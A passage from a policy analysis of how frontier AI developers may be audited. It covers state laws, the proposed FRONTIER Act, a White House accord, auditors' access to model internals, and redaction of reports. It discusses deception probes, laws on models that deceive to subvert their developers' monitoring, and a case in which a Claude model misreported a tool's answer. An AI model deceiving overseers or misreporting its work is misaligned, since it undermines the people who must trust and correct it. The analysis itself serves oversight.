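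The audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duty, and that section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a system card cited a clean probe result as evidence that a model would not escape its developer's control, the auditor would have reason to ask for the probe's miss rate. The Act excuses statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time, so a developer that honestly overestimated a new method might not have broken the law.

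Interpretability could also inform incident reporting. Illinois requires developers to report within 72 hours if a model uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it. Evidence from activations might help staff decide whether a false statement was deception or a mistake, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer. A probe alarm would probably not be reportable if the model did nothing deceptive, because the definition depends on what the model did.

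Other new state measures concern who may audit. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition advised legislators in Illinois and testified for the California measures, so it supported laws it describes here. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo may have to join the California register if it covers them. Neither California nor Virginia has yet decided what evidence an auditor should collect.

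### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for audits of AI developers is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. Large developers, those that over three years have revenues above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce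 Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. In the evaluation-awareness probe example, a verifier could conclude that the company ran the probe as promised but that the probe missed too much to be useful.

Both kinds of auditor would get access to "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary". "Systems" is broader than "materials", the word in the Illinois Act, and it would be hard to argue that it excludes models. But the bill, like the Illinois Act, defines model weights without mentioning them in the access clauses. A verifier would still have to show that reading activations was reasonably necessary, and a reluctant developer could cite the poor record of white-box tools in AuditBench to argue that it was not.

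The bill gives verifiers stronger protection than it gives compliance auditors. A developer could impose only reasonable security rules on them, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Verifiers would have to describe any material limit on their access. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time and certify that it left out nothing material. A new finding that invalidated an earlier favourable conclusion would require a further report within seven days.

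Some of the bill's provisions would suit evidence about internals unusually well. A verifier would have to submit its metrics and methods to get a licence, with a plan for keeping them up to date, and could lose the licence if technology made them obsolete. That would let the government accept an interpretability method without writing it into law. Officials could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". But the bill requires developers and verifiers to keep reports and supporting materials for five years without expressly requiring anyone to keep the exact checkpoint. Without the checkpoint, a second verifier could recalculate a probe's scores but not rerun the probe.

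No single measurement could settle the verifier's final judgement. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A finding about the model's internals might change the estimated probability of some harm, but it could not determine how much benefit would justify that probability.

The bill would also replace much of existing state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois has prepared for a less drastic arrangement, in which a developer could comply with its Act by following a federal law with equally strict audits.

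### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

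1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later write the measures into law.

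Internal evidence could plausibly enter an audit through the third layer. If a company uses probes to watch for deception during training, the probes are one of its controls, and an outside auditor has to find out whether they work. The auditor would need their false-alarm rate, their miss rate and their results on unfamiliar kinds of deception, which is what an internal-mechanism report contains. If a company monitors only its models' outputs, its auditor would not have this reason to examine the models' internals.

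The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors may therefore be hired before there are standards for the controls they will assess, so the early audits will probably rely on whatever criteria each company and its auditor agree on.

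### How the rules compare

The last column asks whether an internal-mechanism report would satisfy any duty under each rule.

| Rule | Who may inspect | Weights or activations | Evidence that counts | What becomes public | Would a report on internals satisfy a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Not named, but the access clause is broad | Whatever helps establish compliance or systemic risk | No duty to publish the evaluation | No, though it could support the developer's duty to evaluate and document |
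| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators | "Appropriate" access, with no fixed minimum | State-of-the-art model evaluations | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Partly, as one of several evaluations |
| California SB 53 | No outside auditor | No | The developer's own assessments | Framework and model reports, with redactions | No, though a developer could include it |
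| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Not named; "materials" is open to dispute | Evidence of compliance, under accepted auditing standards | Summary and redacted audit report | Only if the framework promises such work |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | An auditor the developer hires | Not named; "systems" is broader | Evidence that the developer follows its framework | Summary and redacted audit report | Only if the framework promises such work |
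| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Not named; "systems" is broader | Methods in the verifier's approved plan | Summary and redacted assessment report | No, but it could support the verifier's judgement |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An external auditor or evaluator | No terms of access | Evidence that controls work | No publication among the four layers | No, but it could show whether a probe used as a control works |

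Under the Illinois Act, a developer may publish its required disclosures in a system card or model card, so it would not need a separate document for findings about a model's internals. The Act also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, but it does not specify which fields they must contain. The summaries would help outsiders compare results if developers reported the same fields.

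### Who is qualified to audit

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Before the law passed, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls the duty impossible to meet because there are also no certified auditors or established methods, and says companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. NYU Stern considers a similar argument weak because the audits don't begin until 2028, checking a company's own promises needs less technical agreement than judging safety, and the law should itself encourage people to develop expertise.

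An accountant can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept the records. NetChoice's objection is much stronger against audits that rely on a model's internals, because specialists still disagree about which method to use and what score is good enough.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also warns that researchers still find it very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. These problems affect behavioural tests as well as probes, and a licensed auditor with complete access would still face them.

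Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. If an auditor helped design a control and then approved it, or agreed to exclude the main risks, customers might still read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

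Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. The gap is still real, and Desai does not claim that accreditation is enough. The article argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls and records, but that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Assessing a finding about internals would require both kinds of expertise, since an accounting firm may not notice that a probe lacks a control, and an interpretability researcher may not ask whether the company kept the unfavourable results.

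Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license verifiers. It would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, so the threat of losing a licence would have to provide much of the deterrence that liability provides in other professions.

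Desai points to an early attempt to combine auditing and technical expertise. The accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC have announced a service that pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent retesting would suit probes, because their results may no longer hold after a model update. It also costs money, and Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

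### What the public and regulators get to read

Even a thorough audit may leave outsiders little to check. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The layer number, the fitted probe and the test prompts could all qualify as trade secrets or security information, and without them readers would have only a claim and a score.

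Illinois officials may see no more of a report than the public does. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state agency has an explicit right to the unredacted report, though developers must keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain some. Without a clear right to see them, officials would have trouble judging whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weak result.

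The FRONTIER Act handles this better for the largest developers. The Commerce Department and the Attorney General could obtain a verifier's full report and supporting materials on request. If officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the department to review it, and the department would have to decide within 30 days. Journalists and researchers could not get the material through freedom-of-information law, so the public would depend on officials to challenge excessive secrecy.

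A June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration did not publish. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, AI policy advocates urged the president to release the framework and develop it openly. They objected to secrecy about the process, which is separate from secrecy about a particular model. A government can publish the tests it expects, the access it demands and the rules for redaction without revealing any company's weights, layers or prompts.
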